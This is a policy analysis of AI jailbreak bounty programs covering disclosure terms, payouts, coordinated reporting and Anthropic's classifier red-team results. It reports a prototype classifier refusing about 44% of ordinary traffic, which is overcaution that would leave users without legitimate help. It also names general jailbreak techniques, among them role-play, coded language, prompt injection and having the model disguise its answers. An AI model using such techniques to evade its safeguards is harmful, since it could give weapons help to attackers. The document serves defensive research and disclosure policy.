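A confidentiality agreement could set different rules for different parts of a jailbreak report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but letting testers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let testers tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. The table extends their proposal.

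| Information | Danger after a fix | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model's harmful answers | Unchanged | Keep them secret permanently |
| The exact prompt | Lower, unless it works elsewhere or inspires a variation | Share it only with affected developers and whoever coordinates the fix |
| A general description of the technique | Usually low | Publish after a fixed period |
| The jailbreak's existence, severity and time to repair | Very low | Publish after a fix or at the deadline, whichever comes first |

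Companies can loosen confidentiality terms. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners in Anthropic's defensive security project originally asked for confidentiality, but that Anthropic later changed the terms so they could share key information about software flaws outside the project. A similar change would work for general descriptions of jailbreaks.

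A set publication date is better than a rule that testers may publish once the flaw is fixed, because the developer decides when its classifier is good enough and could keep deciding that it isn't. Ninety days is a reasonable starting point because software companies already use it. If the developer needs longer, someone else should decide whether to grant an extension.

Disclosure deadlines put less pressure on companies when the flaw concerns weapons. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. If this had been a software flaw, he could have published the details after 90 days to force a response, but publishing this technique could have helped someone make the weapon. He could safely publish the date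 of his report and the lack of a substantive reply, which he and Gleave eventually did.

They suggest that companies may ignore such reports partly from fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could later help show negligence. They don't have direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence. If the fear is common, an agreement between developer and tester won't be enough to get a reply, and a law or an outside organization would have to require one.

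Aggregate statistics would reveal even less about individual techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Companies should also publish the number of testers and roughly how many hours they worked, so that readers can interpret these figures. If 40 testers at one company find two universal jailbreaks and 400 at another find six, the second company looks worse, but it had only 1.5 findings per 100 testers, compared with 5 at the first.

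Even then, the testers at one company may be more skilled. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, avoids this problem by testing four leading models under identical conditions and estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. That's a better way to compare companies, while bounty statistics would better show how quickly each company repairs its own model.

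### Sharing between developers

For years, developers have discussed sharing jailbreaks with each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, which refers to the White House commitments of 2023, called for a process through which developers could tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic was already piloting such a process with other AI companies.

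As of 2026, the Frontier Model Forum runs the main channel through which competing developers share findings. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have since shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The Forum handles the confidentiality, intellectual property and antitrust issues that might otherwise stop competitors from exchanging such material.

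This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that companies don't share flaw reports by default. Both accounts could be right, because Longpre and colleagues studied public reporting systems and the Forum's exchange is confidential. The Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks its members share, how quickly, or whether any came from bounties. Anthropic's terms would let it pass on a tester's jailbreak, but the tester has no obvious way to know whether it did.

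The channel also leaves out many companies. In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are the many companies that build products on other companies' models. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that developers may also voluntarily share preliminary results from internal red-teaming with governments, and calls for clearer protections to encourage sharing.

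Until the Forum accepts reports from outside, the finder has to do most of the work of reporting a flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible disclosure policy* asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each organization separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

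### An independent coordinator

The most developed proposal for an outside organization comes from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They ask researchers to use a standard report that identifies the system, describes how to reproduce the flaw and lists the policies it violates. When a flaw shows up in a model's outputs, the report should also include how often it occurs. They ask developers to protect good-faith researchers, set up bounties that cover safety as well as security, and let researchers report anonymously and still take part while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw.

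A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then send each report to everyone who needs it, which could include data providers, model developers, app developers, hosting services and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the delay and help handle extension requests. A single developer could no longer keep a finding secret indefinitely, and testers would no longer have to guess which companies use a particular model.

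App developers especially need a coordinator. Piao and colleagues classed 44% of the AI companies they studied as "silent," meaning that their policies don't mention AI flaws. Many of these companies make generative AI applications. A tester who found a jailbreak affecting fifty such apps would have trouble finding the right person to tell at most of the companies.

Sending a jailbreak to more organizations makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it before the deadline, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three recipients and 26% with thirty. If a jailbreak gives help with biological weapons, the coordinator should probably send the full prompt only to companies that can change the model or its classifier, and send everyone else a warning. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They designed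 FLARE-AI so that it doesn't store reports centrally and reporters choose who receives each one.

Part of this system already exists. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws between companies since 1988. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC's case-handling system, according to the university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. FLARE-AI can warn several companies at once, but it doesn't pay finders or give them permission to attack anything.

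Mozilla's 0DIN buys flaws in many companies' AI models and coordinates their disclosure, much as brokers do for software flaws. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* traces this approach to programs that iDefense launched in 2002 and TippingPoint launched in 2005. 0DIN recommends that finders first send a general summary and the names of the affected models. It tells them within three business days whether the finding is in scope, so they can find out without revealing the technique.

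A broker like this has less reason than a developer to hide how weak a model is, but it still needs funding and depends on developers to act on its reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties at a similar clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would then depend partly on money from the companies whose models were jailbroken, so those companies shouldn't be able to withdraw funding because they dislike how a jailbreak was graded.

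### Researchers who refuse to sign

Some people won't accept these terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were mostly critical. One commenter said the work suited their interests but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign an NDA for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Nobody seems to have counted how many capable testers stay away because of these terms.

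Someone who refuses a program's secrecy terms loses the chance of an award and the authorization to attack the safeguards. Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreak reports and OpenAI has a form, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that such a person has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons. But neither channel comes with an agreed publication date, so neither is a good substitute for coordinated disclosure.

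Many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting a developer's nondisclosure agreement. This does little harm when the trick only makes a chatbot swear, but it's very hard to justify for a universal jailbreak that gives help with weapons. Even if the developer's terms are unreasonable, the people who could get hurt have no part in that dispute. Publication may force a quick fix, but until then anyone can use the technique, and it may keep working on other models long afterward.

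A researcher in this position could report the jailbreak without signing anything, send it to CERT/CC as well, and tell the developer when they intend to publish a general description. If the developer did nothing, the researcher could publish that description and the date of their report, without the prompt or the answers. They would still face some risk, because their testing might have broken the developer's terms of service.

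Developers could get fewer people to refuse to take part by accepting jailbreaks from anyone under ordinary coordinated disclosure, and requiring an NDA only from those who want the secret questions or free access to a model. Triage would take more work, because some outsiders would send jailbreaks that fail the developer's test. The developer could ask for a short summary first, as 0DIN does, and then test the few jailbreaks that look serious on the secret questions itself.

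## How much programs pay, and for what

Testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement give up the chance to publish, so money is the main reward a developer can offer them. The table shows the highest reward each program has offered for a single finding and when that offer took effect.

| Program | From | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | April 2023 | $20,000 |
| | March 2025 | $100,000 |
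| | November 2026 | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | 2025 | $25,000 |
| | July 2026 | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | August 2024 | $15,000 |
| | May 2025 | $25,000 |
| | By March 2026 | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | July 2026 | None announced |
| Google, AI products | October 2025 | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

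OpenAI doubled its biology reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has more than doubled what it first offered for universal jailbreaks. It's less clear whether Anthropic pays for cyber jailbreaks. It mentioned no reward when it opened that program. El lado del mal calls the program a bug bounty, which suggests payment, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it doesn't pay. Testers should probably assume the work is unpaid.

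The maximums can give a misleading idea of what most findings earn. In OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the $100,000 maximum was for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". Just before the November 2026 increase, a flaw that let someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500, according to an example in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The security firm Parameter Labs got $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, an amount described as low compared with what competitors pay in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

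### How OpenAI and Google calculate a reward

The base payment in OpenAI's security bounty depends on severity. OpenAI pays a base of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. It then multiplies the base by up to three bonuses. According to Punto Informatico, two of these are 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third depends on the tester's level in a five-tier loyalty program. The top tier must be worth 1.15, because OpenAI's example of the largest payment is $171,925, which equals $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15.

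The same multipliers raise $30,000 to $51,577, OpenAI's new figure for the one-click account takeover. A newcomer who reports an equally serious flaw in an older feature and demonstrates it equally well would get $34,500.

The quality bonus pays for work that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise have to do themselves. The recent-feature bonus encourages testers to examine code that few people have looked at. OpenAI tried something similar in spring 2025, when it doubled the range for one kind of access flaw from $200–$6,500 to $400–$13,000 for about five weeks, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). OpenAI has a reason to keep experienced testers with a loyalty bonus, since someone who already knows the products will probably find the next bug sooner. That bonus is harder to justify from a newcomer's point of view, because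 a bug is worth the same to OpenAI whoever finds it.

OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it hadn't yet paid for. According to Help Net Security, it pays the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days if the new rates would have given more. Without a rule like this, testers who expected an increase would earn more by waiting a few weeks to report a flaw.

Google's AI program uses the category of attack and the product's tier. SecurityWeek gives these maximums for its two most serious categories:

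| | Flagship products | Standard products | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $15,000 | Not given |
| Leaking sensitive data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise Google's top reward for AI bugs to $30,000, according to Mezha's *Google платитиме до $30 000 за виявлення багів у штучному інтелекті*. One panel reviews every report and pays the most that the report could earn as either a security or an abuse finding, so testers don't lose money by miscategorizing a report.

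### Who gets paid for a jailbreak

Jailbreak bounties have fewer multipliers, but they differ in how many people can win. Suppose a program offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer ten questions. Priya submits one on Monday, and Quentin submits the same technique on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Rosa submits a different technique that gets less detailed answers from the model. Sam's technique works on only nine of the questions.

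| Rule | Priya | Quentin | Rosa | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finder only | $25,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| First finder, plus discretionary partial awards | $25,000 | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed | Perhaps something |
| Every novel finding | $25,000 | Nothing | $25,000 | Nothing |
| Every novel finding, on a sliding scale | $25,000 | Nothing | Less than $25,000 | Depends on the scale |

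OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak, $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts, and smaller discretionary awards for partial wins. In its July 2026 notice, OpenAI dropped the word "first" and offered $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak". It may now pay several finders, but the notice is unclear.

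Anthropic uses the last rule. It pays up to $35,000 "per novel, universal jailbreak", depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

Paying only the first successful researcher limits the developer's total payout and encourages people to report quickly. It also gives everyone else a reason to stop once someone has won, even though the developer would benefit from learning of a second, unrelated vulnerability. Paying for every novel finding avoids that problem, so it suits a continuing program better. The developer then has to decide whether two researchers' techniques are the same, with thousands of dollars depending on the decision.

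Developers can also pay more than they promised. For its public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic Will Award Cash for Jailbreaking AI Defense System*. It paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. People deciding whether to enter could not have counted on the extra money. A published minimum for partial results, such as $2,000 for answering eight of ten questions, would help them decide.

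### What a tester can expect to earn

Suppose a first-finder program offers $25,000, 50 equally skilled people enter, and there's a 30% chance that someone succeeds. The developer expects to pay 0.3 × $25,000, or $7,500. Each entrant's expected share is $150, or $7.50 an hour if they each work for 20 hours.

The developer gets 1,000 hours of skilled work for an average of $7,500. Seven times out of ten it pays nothing but still learns that 50 people failed to break its safeguards.

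These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's 2024 program suggests they aren't far off. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it, or over 16 hours each on average, for a reward of up to $15,000. A single maximum award divided by those hours comes to less than $5 an hour. Anthropic also paid for partial results and could have paid several large awards, so $5 isn't an estimate of what people earned. Still, many participants must have joined for the challenge or thought they were much better than the average entrant.

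Some of them may have been right. Suppose one of the 50 is ten times as likely to win as each of the others, and the overall chance of success is still 30%. That person has about a 5% chance of winning and an expected payout of $1,271, or $64 an hour. Everyone else has an expected payout of $127. A first-finder prize can therefore be reasonable pay for an expert who knows they're an expert and poor pay for everyone else, and newcomers have no good way of telling which group they're in.

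Paying every finder instead of only the first would raise entrants' expected pay much more if the safeguards are weak than if they are strong. Suppose the 50 entrants work independently and there is a 30% chance that at least one succeeds. Each then has about a 0.7% chance, and paying the full $25,000 to everyone who succeeds, even if they use the same technique, would raise each person's expected pay only from $150 to about $178. If the safeguards are weak and each entrant has a 10% chance, each expects about $497 under the first-finder rule, because someone is almost certain to win and only one person can. Paying everyone who succeeds would raise that to $2,500, and the developer would expect to pay $125,000 in total. The first-finder rule therefore mostly protects developers whose safeguards are weaker than they thought.

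Raising the prize may not raise each entrant's expected pay, because a bigger prize can attract more entrants. If 50 people compete for $50,000 and there is a 30% chance that someone wins, each can expect $300. If the bigger prize attracts 50 more people and the chance that someone wins stays at 30%, expected pay falls to $150, the same as before the increase. If entrants succeed independently of one another, the chance rises to 51% and each can expect $255. In both cases the developer gets twice as many hours of testing.

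A private program could pay testers directly for some of their time. For $50,000, OpenAI's bounty for one universal jailbreak, a developer could pay $1,000 to each of 50 accepted testers who worked for 20 hours and submitted a log of what they tried. The developer would get a record of failed attempts and attract skilled people who can't afford to work for nothing. It should keep a prize as well, because some testers would make little effort.

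### Prize contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, runs contests on its Arena platform. Its largest contest opened in October 2026 and offered $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents with planted text. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan planned to release new attack scenarios every week until 2 November.

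A contest can divide its money by rank or by the number of successful attacks. Suppose three people share an $8,000 pool after making 40, 30 and 10 successful attacks. Paying by count gives them $4,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Paying by rank might give them $6,000, $2,000 and nothing. Paying by count rewards people for submitting many slight variations of one trick, which are useless for finding new weaknesses but fairly helpful for training a classifier. Paying by rank concentrates the money on the best testers, but if rank depends on the same count, it also rewards submitting variations.

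If a contest always pays out its whole pool, the entrants as a group face much less risk than in a first-finder bounty. With 300 serious entrants, a $300,000 pool pays an average of $1,000 each, or $50 an hour for 20 hours' work. But Kahn reports that the Arena's chat channel had grown to about 15,000 members. If all of them took part, the average would be $20.

The contest also runs its attacks in simulated environments, where a planted message can't reach a stranger's account, whereas in an ordinary bounty for agents it could. Gray Swan requires a person to drive each agent being tested and bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. But the contest can't cover everything a real product does, and attacks discovered after it ends don't win a prize.

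Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models. In the first contest, in September 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill. Fredrikson benefits from making his testers sound scarce, but the work has clearly become harder. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best performers to work on real testing engagements, which some entrants may value more than the prize.

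### What a reward has to compete with

Bounties compete first with ordinary paid work. Someone who can charge $100 an hour gives up $2,000 by spending 20 hours on a bounty. To break even, they'd need an 8% chance of winning $25,000, or a 4% chance of winning $50,000. The average entrant in the example above has a 0.6% chance. Testers with good alternatives will therefore enter only if they think they're far better than average, enjoy the work, or expect it to lead to a job.

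Participants also value being able to publish their findings, because a striking jailbreak can bring immediate attention when posted or give a researcher a paper. A developer that forbids both has to pay more to compensate. It could probably attract the same people for less money by letting winners describe their technique in general terms once the flaw is fixed.

CyberExperts' *OpenAI's Six-Figure Bug Bounty* argues that bigger rewards make people more likely to report flaws to OpenAI than to sell them to brokers, post them publicly or keep them to themselves. This is plausible for a security flaw that exposes strangers' chats, which has obvious buyers. It's less convincing for jailbreaks, which may not stay valuable for long. A buyer who uses one heavily risks exposing it to the developer, which can then block it for everyone.

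A developer doesn't have to outbid every criminal, because many people wouldn't sell a method of getting help with weapons at any price, and those who would may not want to give a bounty program their name. Without a bounty, most finders would simply not report the method, and a few thousand dollars is enough to get them to report it.

### Why safety findings earn less than security flaws

OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500, a quarter of the top base amount for a critical security flaw and less than a tenth of the amount for an exceptional one. According to SecurityWeek, to earn the maximum a tester has to report a high-severity issue that is consistently reproducible and include clear steps for fixing or reducing it. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI also excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known.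 Meeting these conditions takes at least as much work as reporting a security flaw.

OpenAI hasn't published its reasons for the difference, but several are plausible. The loss from a stolen database is easier to measure than the harm from a hijacked agent, which depends on what the attacker does with it. More buyers compete for security flaws. A developer that doesn't know how many reports a new program will attract also has good reason to start with low payments. OpenAI's security bounty itself started at $20,000 and rose to $100,000 in two years.

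Developers may have paid little because many people could find safety problems just by typing into a chat window. Fredrikson's account suggests that this is much less true of agents, so this reason for low pay is getting weaker.

Programs can avoid this gap, as Google does. A researcher who gets Gmail's assistant to leak a user's inbox through a planted email could earn up to $15,000 before bonuses. The reward for the same attack on ChatGPT would be at most $7,500 under OpenAI's safety bounty, unless OpenAI's staff moved the report to the security program. OpenAI didn't promise to pay the higher amount when it launched the safety bounty. It should adopt Google's rule, because the victim loses the same emails whichever team handles the report.

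Safety findings sometimes earn more than security findings. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a biology jailbreak, compared with a $30,000 base for an ordinary critical security flaw. The higher reward makes sense because a biology jailbreak takes rare skills and could contribute to many deaths. The biology reward is also nearly all-or-nothing, whereas the security bounty pays for medium and high-severity flaws as well.

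### The cost of weak machine-written reports

Higher rewards also attract people who submit whatever a language model writes. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software bounty, citing "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". The bounty had opened in August 2022 and paid from $100 to more than $30,000, according to DCOD's *Google suspend son bug bounty open source submergé par l'IA* (2026).

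The freeze is partial. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) explains that it doesn't affect earlier reports, that Google may still accept some flaws through its cloud program, and that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google still takes reports of attacks on the process that builds and distributes its software, such as leaked signing keys, and still pays up to $15,000 for security improvements to its open-source projects.

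The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also ended their bounty in January 2026, after receiving seven AI-generated submissions in sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Intel, which had offered up to $100,000 per flaw, stopped paying cash rewards in mid-September. Experts suspect AI-generated reports were the cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but Intel hasn't confirmed it.

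A bounty program pays rewards only for valid reports, but the developer also pays its staff to read the invalid ones. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate, 1% of reports are valid, and a valid one earns $500. The sender makes an average profit of $4 per report. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and takes half an hour to check each report, the developer spends $5,000 checking 100 reports to find one that earns $500.

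Before language models, a convincing report might have taken ten hours to write, so few people would have sent one with a 1% chance of success. If a report costs $1 to produce with a model and the reward is $500, the sender breaks even when only one in 500 is valid. Cutting the reward to $250 would still leave a sender with a 1% success rate an average profit of $1.50 per report, and it would discourage people who do careful work.

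Quality bonuses don't solve the problem of weak AI reports, because an invalid report earns nothing with or without a 15% bonus. Clubic notes that OpenAI didn't present its new bonuses as a response to that problem. The bonuses could still help a little by encouraging honest testers to send reports that engineers can check quickly.

A refundable deposit would work better. If the sender had to put down $10 per report and lost it when the report was invalid, they would lose an average of $5.90 per report instead of making $4. A careful tester who is right half the time would forfeit an average of $5 per report but earn $250 in rewards. However, some testers can't easily pay even a small deposit, and a company that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject reports. It could avoid that conflict of interest by giving the money to charity.

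AI can also find real flaws faster than people can repair them. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, said they were "completely overwhelmed" after AI-assisted bug hunters pushed the count to a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware. Deposits wouldn't help them, since those reports would presumably be valid. They need more people to make repairs. In March 2026 a group including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security projects, partly to deal with poor AI-generated reports. That seems fair, since companies that sell the models are partly responsible for the extra work.

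### Whether jailbreak bounties will get the same flood

The programs that Google, curl and Intel cut all covered ordinary software flaws. Jailbreak bounties for biology have a strong defense against fake reports because participation is by invitation. A tester who sent fifty fake reports would lose their place and couldn't get back in by opening another account.

Most false jailbreak reports also take less work to reject than false reports of flaws in a programming language. To check a claimed language flaw, an engineer may have to read unfamiliar code and write a new test. For a claimed universal jailbreak, the developer already has the test questions. It can automatically run the submitted technique against all of them and discard it if the model refuses, before anybody reads the report. Someone still has to carefully read the answers that pass, because testers have found ways to score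 well on automated grading with harmless material.

The bigger risk for these programs is a flood of working jailbreaks, because someone could write a script that generates thousands of attacks and keeps the successful ones. This wouldn't increase reward costs if the developer pays only the first finder. But if it pays for every novel finding, its staff would have to work out how many of, say, 300 working prompts were meaningfully different. A sensible limit would be to pay once for the method that generated them and ask for the prompts as training data.

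OpenAI's public safety bounty is more exposed to fabricated reports than its private one, because anyone can enter, it pays up to $7,500, and a language model can easily invent a believable hijack of an agent. OpenAI can reject many of these reports because it requires a hijack to work at least half the time, but someone still has to set up the accounts and run the attack. Anthropic's security bounty has a similar weakness. It doesn't reward reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the issue, but a model can write a detailed report of an issue that doesn't exist.

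OpenAI could make testers do more of this checking. It could provide a dummy inbox and a standard agent, let anyone run a planted message against them twenty times, and accept a hijacking report only with the resulting log. This would screen out machine-written reports of imaginary flaws before they reached an engineer. Attacks that don't fit the standard test would need another route, perhaps open only to people who have already sent in a valid report.

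## What participants found, and what programs have reported

Most of the public evidence about what jailbreak bounties find comes from two tests that Anthropic ran on its classifiers. In the private test in 2024, 183 people spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a test to the public, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week. The two groups attacked different systems under different rules, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

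### The private test

To build the system for the private test, Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. Such a list might permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to scale up production of restricted chemicals. A model trained without refusals then wrote examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers created more examples by translating and rewording these and disguising some as jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checked the user's message, and the other checked the model's reply as it appeared and could cut it off partway through.

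Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants included professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers. Anthropic told them how the system worked and gave them two months to work on ten questions.

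Anthropic did not record participants' hours directly, so it had to estimate them. It counted the time slices in which each person was active in its usage logs, then adjusted the totals using a survey in which participants reported their own hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "more than 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually cites therefore reflects the low end of the range, though Sharma and colleagues warn that relying on self-reports may have inflated all of these numbers.

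Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports. No report showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but nine showed it answering more than six at that level. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $519 per active participant and $20 per estimated hour. If it had paid only one top award, the average would have been $5 an hour. Someone whose attacks all failed would have earned only the $50 Anthropic paid for each completed survey.

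The biggest problem with this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, nearly all of it presumably harmless. A classifier can stop every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless requests the system refuses. Anthropic could not have sold a product that refused almost half of its customers' questions.

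The participants' prompts were useful after the program ended, because Anthropic could replay them against other systems. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of them:

| System | Prompts that got a sufficiently detailed answer |
|---|---|
| Model trained without refusals | About 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | About 14% |
| The same model with the classifier on inputs | 2% |
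| The same model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Almost all of the protection came from the classifiers. The first row is low because many testers, to get past the safeguards, had changed the questions so much that even a model with no safeguards didn't give a useful answer.

### The public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that was practical for customers. It covered only chemical weapons, used classifiers based on a smaller model and had a much longer list of harmless topics. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In tests with software-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of transforming prompts got the model to answer all ten test questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the system would also resist universal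 jailbreaks.

The public challenge that Anthropic opened on 3 February 2025 was also about chemical weapons, so it probably used classifiers close to this version, though Anthropic doesn't specify them in its account.

| | Private test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
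| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader after each attempt |
| Paid in total | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most effective techniques were coded language, role-playing, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, all of which people had been using for years.

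According to HackerOne, the 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic's chart shows exactly 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who tried and never passed it. The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $162 per participant, but four teams received all of it.

The public system was easier to beat for several reasons. It was probably much less strict, and participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have retrained them and investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. The change in strictness and the instant grading probably mattered most, but the two tests differed in too many ways to tell how much each contributed.

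### Four later systems

Anthropic kept testing its classifiers with bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Model it protected | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
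|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a stronger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers got past the separate classifiers in the first row by getting the model to disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. A classifier that reads the question and answer together catches more of these answers, but Anthropic's version cost 50% more to run. To save money, the third system screens every exchange with a cheap classifier and sends about 10% of them to a better one. The fourth replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a very small classifier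 that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already done most of the computation the probe needs, so the fourth system costs 3.5% as much to run as the first.

The first row probably shows the results of the bounty Anthropic announced in May 2025, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model and the size of the reward match. If this is the same bounty, it worked very well. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Participants found one such attack on the second system, and it took 100 hours to find.

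Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the plain-language summary of the paper, reports that people found one universal jailbreak in a bounty on the earlier classifiers. That presumably refers to the public challenge and leaves out the four in the paper. The summary also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the older system that the paper uses for its robustness comparison refused only 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third relative to that system.

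The paper's evidence that the newest system is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. If the newest system were no better than the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the third system, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the oldest is stronger, since testers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries against the newer designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the oldest.

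For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers the four old ones with their marking schemes, which probably helped the testers. It paid more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so paying less for it could lower the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found even if the classifiers were no better.

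### How much a null result shows

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT), which drops to 5% when rT is about 3. So after T hours without a success, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T, because any higher rate would probably have produced at least one.

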